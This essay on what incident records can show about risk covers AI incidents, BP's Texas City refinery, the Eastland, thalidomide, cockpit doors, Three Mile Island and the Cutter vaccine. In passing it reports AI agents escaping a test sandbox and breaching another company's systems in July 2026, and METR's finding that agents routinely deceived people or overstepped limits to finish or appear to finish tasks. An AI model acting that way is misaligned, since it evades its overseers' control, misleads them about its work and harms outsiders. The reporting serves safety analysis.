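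These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true probability may be zero. A clean record is never evidence of danger, but it is weak evidence of safety when n is small, and weaker still when nobody was looking carefully. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects in a trial, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary surveys. If 99% of a city's residents respond and none report a burglary, burglary is at least rare there, but the same result from 10% of residents is much weaker evidence.

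The rule can account for imperfect detection. If monitors notice only half of all escapes, the upper limit doubles to 3/(0.5n), or one run in 50 for the developer with 300 clean tests. If they notice only a tenth, it rises to one in 10. The developer also has to start counting again, at least in part, whenever it trains a more capable model, because the new model may be better at escaping.

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, much as journalists and volunteers supply AI incident databases, and nobody knows how many cases go unreported. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to classify how common a side effect is. For a side effect that never appeared in the trials, the guidance favours the rule of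 three, even though this can make it seem more common than it is.

### The refinery with a good safety record

A company can have plenty of incident data and still misread it. On March 23, 2005, explosions and fires at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating their excellent record on personal injuries, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

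The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that, while restarting part of the refinery, operators pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A gauge showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling. The liquid eventually shot out of a vent stack, a 1950s design with no flare to burn off vapour safely, and formed a cloud that ignited near the trailers where the contractors worked. The CSB concluded that the very low injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of the refinery's safety.

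BP also set up an independent panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, to assess its safety culture and oversight. The panel was told to leave the causes of the explosion to the CSB. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once. It depends on things like equipment inspections, alarms and engineering. A company can lower its injury rate with better boots and more handrails while its gauges go unrepaired. The panel found that BP had reduced personal injuries and wrongly taken this as a sign that process safety was acceptable at its five US refineries.

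The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency responsible for workplace safety, also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. CSB investigators found that this had reduced its attention to rarer catastrophic accidents. OSHA had inspected Texas City several times, mainly after deaths there, without recognising that a disaster was likely. After the explosion it found 301 violations of the most serious kind, and BP paid a $21 million fine.

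Texas City shows that a low rate of small accidents can coexist with a high risk of a large one, but this case alone does not establish that injury rates and major accidents are unrelated. Insurance Journal reports that BP and Transocean officials were praising workers for a low injury rate aboard the Deepwater Horizon oil rig on the day it exploded in 2010, but people remember such ceremonies because of what followed. Many other sites must have celebrated a good safety record without a major accident afterward.

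Other small events at Texas City would have been much better warnings because, unlike a sprained ankle, they could have led to the same disaster. Flammable material had escaped from the same stack eight times before. Three of those releases were in no BP database, and the company investigated only two as safety incidents. In the previous five years, liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and operators had not reported it. Similarly, the number of wrong answers a chatbot gives probably does little to predict whether an agent will escape from a sandbox. A far better warning of the July breach came in May 2026, when an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet.

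### What incident data can still show

If 2,000 incidents in external use are on record and the reports are accurate, at least 2,000 happened, however many others went unnoticed. A single well-documented case can also prove that something is possible. Since July 2026, for example, people can no longer reasonably argue about whether a model under test would break into another company's systems. It is therefore much easier to establish from incident data that a stage is dangerous than that it is safe, and a legislator who sees thousands of people harmed by released products has a sound reason to act on that harm.

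The details of incidents are often more useful than the total. METR's catalogue is a poor guide to which company is safest, but 25 of its 44 cases combine deception with going beyond the task, and most of those from public documents seem to have happened in real use. From these cases and its other research, METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. It knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. These findings help in choosing controls, even though nobody knows the true number of cases.

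Experts can also learn from a biased record if they know how people use the technology. Abraham and colleagues returned to the self-driving car incidents and read the reports without using California's official data. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in the state in February 2016, the first recorded incident involving its competitor Cruise in June 2022, and the October 2023 incident after which Cruise left the market. The last two matched important shifts in risk that the statistical analysis had also detected. This was not a blind test, because the researchers had already seen the official figures. The turning points also reflect where companies operated more than how safely they drove.

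Changes over time are easier to interpret than comparisons between stages, if detection and disclosure stay fairly constant or analysts can adjust for them. Abraham and colleagues made such adjustments for 296 incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). They used Google searches to adjust for public attention, and the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to adjust for tool availability. The adjusted figures rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for 43 months. The result held when they varied their assumptions, but software popularity is only a rough measure of how many deepfakes people make.

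People often want to make stronger claims than incident records can support. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline said such fraud was taking place on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a study. The incidents were good evidence that deepfakes had become a lasting problem, but they could not show how much fraud was taking place.

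## Past rules that followed the visible failure and missed the larger risk

Nobody can know yet how well the rules written after the AI incidents of 2026 will work, but there are decades of evidence about rules written after incidents involving older technologies. Critics of such rules often cite three stories that are partly true but weaker than commonly believed: the requirements for lifeboats after the *Titanic*, for proof that drugs work after thalidomide, and for locked cockpit doors after September 11, 2001. In each case, critics say, lawmakers fixed what had visibly failed, and people later suffered from something the rule had ignored or made worse.

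### Lifeboats and the *Eastland*

The *Titanic* hit an iceberg in April 1912 with about 2,200 people aboard and lifeboat places for 1,178. About 1,500 died. The shortage was legal, because British rules set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage and the *Titanic* carried more than they required. The ship had also steamed fast towards ice despite radio warnings, its bulkheads were too low to contain the flooding, and the crew lowered many boats partly empty, leaving more than 400 places unused. Governments responded to several of these failures with an ice patrol, new radio rules and changes to hulls. But the shortage of lifeboats was the easiest failure to understand, and it became the centre of an international campaign.

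In April 1912 the Steamboat Inspection Service, which licensed passenger ships in the United States, began basing lifeboat requirements on the number of passengers instead of tonnage (Christensen, 2015, *Remembering the Eastland*). Congress went further in March 1915 with the Seamen's Act.

In July 1915, the owners of the excursion steamer *Eastland* added three lifeboats and six rafts to its top deck. Three weeks later, on July 24, the ship took on 2,500 passengers in Chicago for a company picnic and rolled over while still tied to the dock. Nobody had time to launch a lifeboat, and 844 people died.

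In *What is the “Eastland Phenomena”?*, Lochbaum writes that the *Eastland* took on boats and rafts to comply with new safety laws, and that it very likely would not have capsized if the *Titanic* had not sunk. He uses the *Eastland*'s name for any safety measure that makes people less safe.

The text of the Seamen's Act (U.S. Congress, *An Act To promote the welfare of American seamen*, 1915) makes this doubtful. One section applies the lifeboat rules from July 1, 1915, but another delays the whole Act for eight months, until November, the date Christensen gives. The *Eastland* also fell far short of the Act's requirements. By Christensen's figures, its boats and rafts had room for 776 people, less than a third of the 2,570 it could carry. The Act would have required room for at least half of those aboard on summer voyages across the Great Lakes, and for everyone during the rest of the year.

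The owners had a commercial reason to add boats. Under the 1912 policy, a ship with more lifeboat places could carry more passengers. The *Eastland*'s passenger limit had dropped to 2,000 for the 1913 season because it had too few places. Christensen says the owners feared the Act would cut the limit again, so they added equipment to raise it while they could. The post-*Titanic* rules influenced the owners, but they could have carried fewer people instead of adding boats.

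The most thorough study of the disaster is by George Hilton, an economist and transport historian. *The Eastland Disaster Killed More Passengers Than the Titanic and the Lusitania*, in Smithsonian magazine, reports his conclusion that the post-*Titanic* safety measures made a poorly designed ship top-heavy. Stanford University Press's summary of his book, *Eastland* (Hilton, 1995), also attributes the disaster to earlier changes. The ship was stable when new, but changes during its first season left it only marginally stable, and it nearly capsized in July 1904. The boats and rafts added in 1915 were "the final straw", and the ship capsized the first time it carried its new maximum load.

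### How much the boats weighed

A rough calculation helps to show what a final straw means here. A ship's metacentric height measures how strongly it tends to return upright after a small tilt. It is the distance from the ship's centre of gravity up to the metacentre, the point about which the hull in effect swings. Placing weight high on a ship raises the centre of gravity and shortens this distance. If a ship weighs W tons and someone adds w tons at a height h above the centre of gravity, then, ignoring the slight change in how deep the ship sits:

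Loss of metacentric height = w × h / (W + w)

Hilton thought a ship like the *Eastland* should have had a metacentric height of two to four feet when fully loaded. Smithsonian magazine puts it at four inches on the day. The ship weighed roughly 2,600 tons. Christensen estimates that the new boats and rafts weighed 10 to 14 tons, and that the concrete the owners had laid over rotting decks that spring weighed 30 to nearly 60 tons. The licence also allowed 500 more passengers than in 1913, who would together weigh about 35 tons at 140 pounds each. The heights in this table are assumptions.

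| Added weight | Tons | Height above centre of gravity | Loss of metacentric height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats and rafts | 12 | 20 feet | 1.1 inches |
| 500 more passengers | 35 | 15 feet | 2.4 inches |
| Concrete | 45 | 5 feet | 1.0 inch |

The boats alone lowered the ship's metacentric height by about an inch. But the owners needed them to get the larger licence, so without them the ship would not have carried the extra passengers either, and its metacentric height would have been about 7.5 inches instead of 4. That is a big difference for a ship so close to capsizing, and it supports Hilton's argument. Even so, 7.5 inches is less than a third of the lowest figure he considered normal. The extra passengers reduced the ship's stability more than the boats did, and most of the danger existed long before either was added.

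The calculation leaves out the water in the ballast tanks, which the courts thought decisive. The crew used these tanks to steady the ship, but the tanks had no gauges, so engineers guessed the level from how long the pumps had been running. They also could not pump water directly from one side to the other. A court-appointed commissioner found that the *Eastland* was seaworthy and blamed the engineer for mishandling the tanks. An appeals court upheld this finding in *The Eastland* (FitzHenry, 1935).

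The ruling is weaker evidence against Hilton than it looks. The appeal judges asked only whether substantial evidence supported the commissioner, and the case was about whether the owner could limit what it paid the victims' families. The engineer had died by then, and Hilton considered him a convenient scapegoat. Hilton's explanation and the ruling's are also compatible, since a ship with a margin of four inches needs almost perfect ballast handling.

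Ted Wachholz of the Eastland Disaster Historical Society told WTTW, Chicago's public television station, that the ship had carried the same company's picnic safely the year before, and that the owners had added the boats and rafts since. This fits Hilton's account, although one safe trip is little evidence about a ship that had been listing for years. Estep wrote in the *Marine Review* in 1915, before investigators had settled on a cause, that people had known throughout the ship's career that it lacked stability. One of its earlier owners had offered a reward in newspaper advertisements to anyone who could prove it unseaworthy, but nobody claimed the money.

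### The missing stability test

The *Eastland* needed a stability test, but nobody did one after the builders changed the design, after the owners laid the concrete or after they added the boats. The Steamboat Inspection Service had no power to demand one, and its district supervisor in Cleveland told the official inquiry that he didn't have the staff to do the calculations anyway. Inspectors judged the ship by how it behaved under way, when it was steadier than at the dock.

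Congress had heard about the problem in December 1913, when A. A. Schantz, an executive of a Great Lakes shipping company, told a Senate committee that the extra equipment would make ships top-heavy and probably cause one to capsize. His company would have had to pay for the lifeboats, so senators had a reason to discount his warning. But they could have checked it with a few days' work on one ship. Chicago ran such a test within two weeks of the disaster. Testers loaded the steamer *Christopher Columbus* with 7,500 sandbags of 100 pounds each, moved them all to one side, and found that it leaned by a safe 12 degrees.

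Congress could have kept the lifeboats and required a test of any ship that took on weight high up. The United States eventually adopted such controls. A 1917 law tightened supervision of passenger limits, and Christensen says all of the inquiry's recommendations later became law, although the recommended national board of naval architects took many years.

The lifeboat rule is easy to defend, since it applied to every large passenger ship and the *Eastland* was an unusually bad one. Deciding whether the rule did net harm would require an estimate of how many people lifeboats have saved since 1915, and the people who tell the *Eastland* story don't offer one. The Seamen's Act also required weekly drills and trained crew for each boat, which addressed the *Titanic*'s half-empty boats as well as its missing ones. The rule was sensible for ocean liners, but on a top-heavy excursion steamer that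 seldom went far from land, more of the risk came from the hull.

### Thalidomide and the tests that nobody supervised

Companies sold the sedative thalidomide in West Germany, Britain and many other countries from the late 1950s. Pregnant women took it, often for morning sickness, and about 10,000 babies were born with damaged limbs or organs before its makers withdrew it. The United States seemed to have escaped because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had blocked the drug's sale. She thought the company had tested it inadequately, and President John F. Kennedy gave her a medal for her decision.

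Americans had been taking the drug anyway. Seidman reported in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that more than 2.5 million tablets had gone to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 624 of these patients were pregnant, and women who had taken the drug from American sources early in pregnancy gave birth to ten babies with deformities.

This was legal under the 1938 drug law, which required a company to give the FDA evidence of safety before it sold a new drug but exempted drugs that "qualified" investigators were testing. In practice, nobody supervised these tests, even the ones on people, and a doctor did not have to tell patients that a pill was experimental. Kelsey was reviewing whether the drug could be sold, but the American cases came from the testing stage before that.

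The thalidomide case closely resembles the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models caused harm during tests. In both cases, outsiders who had not agreed to take part in a test bore some of its risk. The comparison is limited because patients were given the drug deliberately, whereas OpenAI never intended its models to leave the sandbox. Thalidomide was also distributed so widely that the test resembled a quiet release.

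Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over prices and marketing, and his bill had stalled until thalidomide made the news. The best-known part of the law requires a company to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a new drug works. That requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because thalidomide worked as a sedative. If the law had included only that requirement, it would be a clear example of a misplaced rule.

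But Congress also changed the rules for testing. Companies now had to notify the FDA before they tried a drug on people, describe the laboratory work they had already done, and submit a detailed plan for the trials. They also had to get patients' consent, although the 1962 law let doctors skip this when they judged it not feasible or against a patient's interests. Companies then had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug, whereas the old law let them start after 60 days unless the agency objected.

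These provisions addressed the stage at which Americans had been harmed. They might not have revealed the danger, since companies did not routinely test drugs on pregnant animals at the time, and thalidomide has little effect on some species. But they would probably have reduced the number of people exposed, because a company would have had difficulty presenting a plan to hand out millions of tablets through 1,200 doctors as a careful experiment.

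### Peltzman's criticism of the 1962 law

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had harmed patients more than they helped them. His work is the best-known attempt to measure the effects of an incident-driven rule. It concerns treatment that patients never received, a harm that no incident database would record.

He first looked for evidence of waste. If companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, he reasoned, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors found out. He used prices and market shares to estimate demand shortly after drugs appeared and again four years later. He found little difference and concluded that there had been little waste to prevent.

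Peltzman built a model of drug development from data before 1962 and used it to predict how many new drugs should have followed. The actual number was persistently lower, according to the magazine Reason, and he attributed the gap to the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) a year from 1951 to 1962, and an average of 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He also cited evidence that the amendments had added at least two years to drug development.

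In Seidman's summary of Peltzman's results, consumers saved about $100 million a year, in dollars of the time, by buying fewer ineffective drugs. They lost $300–400 million a year from the smaller flow of drugs and information, and another $50 million because established drugs faced less competition, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year. Peltzman also compared the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances, but Seidman considers this part highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters or advances to expect.

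Other evidence supported the same conclusion. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, found that the United States lagged well behind Britain in the drugs that became available between 1962 and 1971. Paperwork also grew, with the drug company Parke-Davis submitting 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

Peltzman's argument is probably weakest on waste, where he assumes that doctors can tell within four years whether a drug works. Seidman points out that doctors learn little from experience without large controlled trials. If they couldn't tell, demand for a useless drug would have stayed just as high. Later evidence suggests this happened often. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962 without proof that they worked, and by 1984 it had judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Peltzman's $100 million estimate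 therefore looks too low, though we can't tell from this by how much.

Defenders of the law also replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too. If so, the law caused only part of the gap between Peltzman's prediction and the actual number, though Wardell's comparison with Britain suggests that the law did cause some of it. The harm to patients depends on which drugs were missing, since losing a dozen minor variations on existing sedatives would hurt them little.

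Peltzman's totals are also limited as evidence of misplaced rules because they combine the effects of all the amendments, without separating the cost of proving that a drug works from the cost of supervising trials. They leave out the value of a patient's right to know that a pill is experimental. Someone could accept all his figures and still think that Congress was right to regulate testing.

There is also a safety argument for requiring proof of efficacy. George Larrick, then head of the FDA, testified in 1964 that a dictionary definition of safety would have forced insulin off the market. Regulators can accept a serious risk from a drug that saves lives but not from one that helps people sleep, so they need to know what a drug does before they can say whether it is safe enough. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on sale if it cured leukaemia. In 2006 the agency approved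 it for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict precautions against pregnancy.

Delay in approving drugs is still a concern. *Peltzman Revisited* found that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. Legislators hear much more about the children thalidomide injured than about patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived two years earlier, because usually nobody can identify those patients.

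### Cockpit doors and Germanwings

On September 11, 2001, hijackers took over four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. They got through airport security with knives and then into the cockpits, whose doors were too flimsy to stop them. Crews had also learned to cooperate with hijackers, who until then had usually wanted money, passage or publicity. Among other measures, the American government gave airlines until April 2003 to install cockpit doors that could withstand bullets and forced entry. Other countries adopted similar rules.

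A locked cockpit door protects the pilots from the passengers, but it also lets anyone already inside keep everyone else out. The designers of the Airbus A320 had considered this, so crew members could enter an emergency code that would open the door after a short delay if the pilots were unconscious. Because a hijacker might force a crew member to reveal the code, the designers also gave whoever was inside a switch to keep the door locked. A pilot who wanted to crash the plane could use the same switch.

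On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, an A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door and set the plane to descend. For about ten minutes, as the crew called and someone pounded on the door, the plane descended until it crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Investigators attributed a November 2013 crash in Namibia that killed 33 people to a Mozambican captain who had locked out his co-pilot in the same way.

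The reinforced door kept the Germanwings captain from intervening, but he might have failed even without it. American investigators found that in 1999, before airlines had reinforced doors, a relief co-pilot put EgyptAir Flight 990 into a dive while the captain was out of the cockpit. Egypt disputed this finding. The captain returned to his seat but could not save the plane, and 217 people died. The Germanwings descent was slower, so its captain would have had a better chance if he could have entered the cockpit.

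Even if the doors caused all 183 deaths in the Germanwings and Mozambican crashes, an attack on the scale of September 11 would kill about 16 times as many people. The doors would therefore have prevented more deaths than they caused, on average, if there was more than about a 6% chance that they stopped one such attack. That seems a low threshold, but we can't tell whether the doors met it. No hijacker has repeated the attacks, but passengers now expect to have to fight back and pilots no longer open the door to hijackers, and these changes may have been enough without the reinforced doors.

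In 2008, the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller compared American security measures and estimated that reinforced cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, against $180 million for armed air marshals. The estimates depend on assumptions about how many attacks each measure would prevent, but even with large errors, the doors would still cost far less per life saved. Of the rules in these three cases, the door requirement looks best suited to its own purpose.

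After the Germanwings crash, France's accident investigation bureau focused on the co-pilot's mental illness rather than asking for weaker cockpit doors. Several doctors had treated him in the months before, and none had told the airline or the aviation authorities. He had reason to fear losing his licence and income. The bureau recommended clearer rules on when doctors should break confidentiality, and more support for pilots who seek help.

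Within days of the crash, European regulators had already advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times, a common practice in the United States. The advice addressed the risk of one pilot locking the other out, but a flight attendant may not be able to stop a determined pilot, and the practice meant opening the door more often. In 2016 regulators let airlines drop the practice if they had assessed the risk.

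### Road deaths after the attacks

Many Americans avoided flying after September 11 and drove instead, although driving is much more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months in the previous five years. He estimated in 2004 that the switch had killed about 350 people, more than had died aboard the four planes. In 2006 he extended the period to a year and raised the estimate to about 1,500.

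In 2009, the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon adjusted for weather, road conditions and longer-term trends, and attributed 327 road deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks, nearly three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same period. Their estimate of the total was as high as 2,300. The estimates differ so much because nobody can observe how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks, and each method estimates that number differently.

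The cause is also in dispute. Jenny Su and colleagues noticed that the rise in deaths was concentrated in the north-eastern states, near the attacks, where police were also catching more drunk or drugged drivers. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied in 2012 that deaths had risen most where people drove more, and that the supply of roads and cars explained the extra driving better than distance from New York did.

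Whatever the right number, these deaths resulted from fear of flying, not from the new doors. The doors may even have prevented some road deaths if they made travellers feel safe enough to fly again. Road deaths count against a security rule only if the rule itself discourages people from flying, as baggage screening apparently did. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon found that passenger numbers fell by about 6% when airports began screening all checked baggage, and they thought this drop had led to more than 100 road deaths.

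### What three chosen cases can support

These cases only partly fit the definition of a misplaced rule. Lifeboats were the wrong priority for the *Eastland* but not for an ocean liner. Requiring proof of efficacy would not have protected the Americans who took thalidomide, but the same law's controls on testing targeted the right stage. The cockpit door was the right control against hijackers, but it had a harmful side effect.

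In each case, lawmakers strengthened one protection without requiring anyone to measure its effect on other risks. Nobody tested the *Eastland* after adding the lifeboats. The 1962 law did not require the FDA to count the patients waiting for new drugs, so outside economists tried to do it a decade later. The designers of cockpit doors considered who might be locked out, but regulators did not require a second person in the cockpit everywhere until a pilot had deliberately locked the other one out, and then only temporarily.

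These cases show how a rule can do this kind of damage. Like Love Canal, they can't show how often it happens, because people have little reason to write about a ship that added lifeboats in 1915 and sailed safely for another thirty years.

To estimate how often this happens, researchers would have to list every major accident in an industry over several decades, and the rules that followed, before knowing which rules had worked. They would then have to judge where most of the risk had been at the time, using only what lawmakers could have known. That last condition matters most for the *Eastland*, because a stability test was already possible in 1913 and a witness had told the Senate what might happen without one.

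## Past incidents that led to well-placed rules

A shipping executive had warned the Senate about top-heavy ships before the *Eastland* capsized, and an engineer warned his company before the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant. The engineer, Bert Dunn, worked for Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In February 1978 he wrote to colleagues that operators at another plant with one of its reactors had turned off the emergency cooling when the reactor still needed it, and he wanted the company to send its customers clearer instructions. It still had not done so on March 28, 1979, when the operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake and about half of the reactor's core melted. Investigators later found Dunn's warning, and several of the rules that followed dealt with the reasons nobody had acted on it.

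### Three Mile Island

The accident began at about 4 a.m., when the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds but stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel had gone out, which indicated only that the control system had sent the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed.

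The operators were also watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure. A high level normally meant that the reactor had plenty of water. But steam was forming in the system, and as BTW Media explains, the level no longer reliably measured the water around the core. The reactor was losing water, but the level rose, so the operators cut back the emergency supply.

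After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which a valve stuck open, President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. It reported in October that the accident would have been minor, even with the stuck valve, if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. A better valve, the obvious remedy, would not have addressed the reasons they turned it down. Their instructors had taught them to worry about overfilling the pressurizer, their written procedures were confusing, and more than a hundred alarms had gone off within minutes. Replacing the operators would not have helped much either, since their training had met federal standards and they had scored above the national average in their licensing exams.

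The Kemeny Commission was especially critical of the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, assuming that a plant that could survive this could survive anything smaller. But a large rupture happens so fast that automatic equipment has to handle it, while a small leak can go on for hours, during which people can make mistakes. A federal study had found in 1975 that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review of eight investigations by Congress's audit office, found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but, because of its approach to licensing and design, had considered most of them unimportant. The NRC's rules had been misplaced before the accident, and the accident led it to correct them.

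The commissioners disagreed about some of the remedies. U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on the Three Mile Island Accident* (1979), the record of a hearing the next day, lists separate views from several of them, including Kemeny. Carter rejected their proposal to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. But many of the findings became requirements. BTW Media's list includes simulator training, control room reviews, displays of the most important safety readings, better emergency procedures, and programs for learning from events at other plants. Dunn's warning would have had a much better chance of reaching Three Mile Island if a program for learning from other plants had existed.

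Electricity companies added their own control in December 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives hear one another's grades, and the industry's insurer charges poorly graded plants more. Companies had good reason to take part because another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. The grades are otherwise confidential, which encourages frankness but makes it hard for outsiders to judge INPO's work.

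Plants performed better in the following decades. The NRC counted an average of 2.38 significant events per reactor in 1985 and 0.10 in 1997. According to federal energy statistics, American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 58% in 1985, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

It is hard to say how much of this the reforms caused. The figures for significant events start six years after the accident, so they don't cover the years immediately after it. Output measures reliability rather than safety, and it barely rose in the first five years, perhaps partly because plants had to shut down to install the new equipment. Much of the later rise came as states deregulated electricity and larger companies bought plants, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation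 had raised reactors' output by about 10%.

The reforms also had gaps. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose operators had prompted Dunn's warning, found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither the NRC nor INPO had stopped it.

The main reason to think the rules were well placed is that the commission identified what had turned a stuck valve into a meltdown, and those conditions existed at many other plants. Whether the rules did more good than harm is a separate question, because they made nuclear power more expensive and some of the electricity that replaced it came from coal, which also kills people.

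### The Cutter vaccine

On April 12, 1955, scientists announced that a large trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had succeeded, and the US government licensed six companies to make it the same day. Two weeks later, the government had reports of six polio cases among children who had received vaccine from one of the companies, Cutter Laboratories. Cutter recalled its vaccine the next day at the government's request.

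Some vaccinated children would have caught polio that spring anyway, so investigators had to work out how many cases to expect. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) estimated this from infection rates in the same areas over the previous five years. These are its figures for children vaccinated in the clinics of the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity:

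| Manufacturer | Children vaccinated | Reported cases | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter | 309,000 | 35 | 5 |
| Lilly | 2,514,000 | 29 | 24 |
| Parke Davis | 834,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Pitman-Moore | 411,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Wyeth | 776,000 | 11 | 2 |

Eight times as many children had received Lilly's vaccine as Cutter's, and they had only slightly more cases than expected. A simple count of cases would have made Lilly's vaccine look almost as bad as Cutter's. Investigators also knew where each child had been injected. In 43 of the 55 Cutter cases with complete records, paralysis began in the injected limb, as it tends to in monkeys injected with live virus.

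Many of the victims had not been vaccinated themselves. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall (1955), in *The Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, attributed 204 cases and 11 deaths to Cutter's vaccine by November. Of these cases, 79 were in vaccinated people, 105 in their families and 20 in other contacts. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* gives a later, higher count of 260 cases, 94 of them in vaccinated people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths.

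Government investigators examined the whole industry instead of treating this as one company's failure. The surgeon general said they had found no sign that Cutter had deliberately cut corners (Time, 1955). Manufacturers killed the virus with formaldehyde and expected the vaccine to be safe after a predictable time, but the Public Health Service learned that tests "not infrequently" found live virus after that time. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book on the case, also lists among the causes an inactivation process that the manufacturers did not completely understand.

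The government had missed this because it asked companies for records only of the lots they wanted to sell, not of those they had discarded. Each discarded lot was a near miss, and a large number of them would have shown that the process was unreliable. Government scientists had also released most lots based on these records. They had completed their own tissue culture tests, the more sensitive of the two kinds of test then in use, on only about half.

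Even a good test can miss live virus if the sample is too small. If a lot contains c live virus particles per litre, scattered at random, and testers examine V litres, then:

Chance of finding none = e^(−cV)

Suppose a lot has one live virus particle per litre. A half-litre sample will miss it 61% of the time, and testers need a three-litre sample to reduce that chance to 5%. If each dose is one millilitre, about one dose in 1,000 contains live virus, so a lot of 100,000 doses would expose about 100 children. Real tests are not perfectly sensitive, so they need even larger samples.

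On May 7, the surgeon general recommended suspending vaccinations. From May 13, 18 days after the first report of a case, the government released vaccine only under revised safety standards. It made minimum testing mandatory, increased supervision inside factories and created a larger Division of Biologics Standards. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* credits the incident with leading to modern American rules on vaccine manufacturing.

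By November, Langmuir and his colleagues had found no evidence against any lot released under the new standards. Six months is a short time, but officials were not relying on factory tests alone. A new surveillance unit recorded cases among vaccinated people by lot number, so it could detect a lot that caused cases in different states. It had already linked several cases to a Wyeth lot in which two sets of laboratory tests found no live virus. The cases may have been a coincidence, or the tests may have missed live virus, but without surveillance nobody would have known to investigate.

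The tighter controls also delayed vaccinations. According to Time, only 6.5 million children had been vaccinated by late summer, instead of the 20 million planned. In preliminary studies from 11 states and New York City, unvaccinated children were from two to more than five times as likely as vaccinated children to develop paralytic polio, so the delay probably left some children paralysed. But continuing to use unreliable vaccine would also have been dangerous, and might have led parents to refuse vaccination altogether.

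### How aviation learns from accidents and near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots had misunderstood the controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to TWA's.

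The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such crashes in the United States. It can demand evidence, but it can't write safety rules or fine anyone. Airlines, manufacturers and unions send experts to help collect the facts. The board's staff then write the analysis, and its members vote on the probable cause. American law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives people less reason to hide their mistakes.

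The board then sends recommendations to whoever can act on them, usually the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA must reply within 90 days and can refuse. If it agrees, it may change a procedure, order airlines to modify their aircraft or start writing a regulation. The board tracks each recommendation until it is satisfied or gives up. After the TWA crash, a majority of the board blamed the crew's decision to descend but also criticised the FAA for leaving the terms used in clearances unclear. The FAA then clarified the rules on when pilots may descend.

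A recommendation does not have to address the direct cause of an incident. Oil Spill Response's *Lessons Learned* says that the biggest safety improvements may be indirect, such as providing smoke hoods when removing the risk of fire is impractical.

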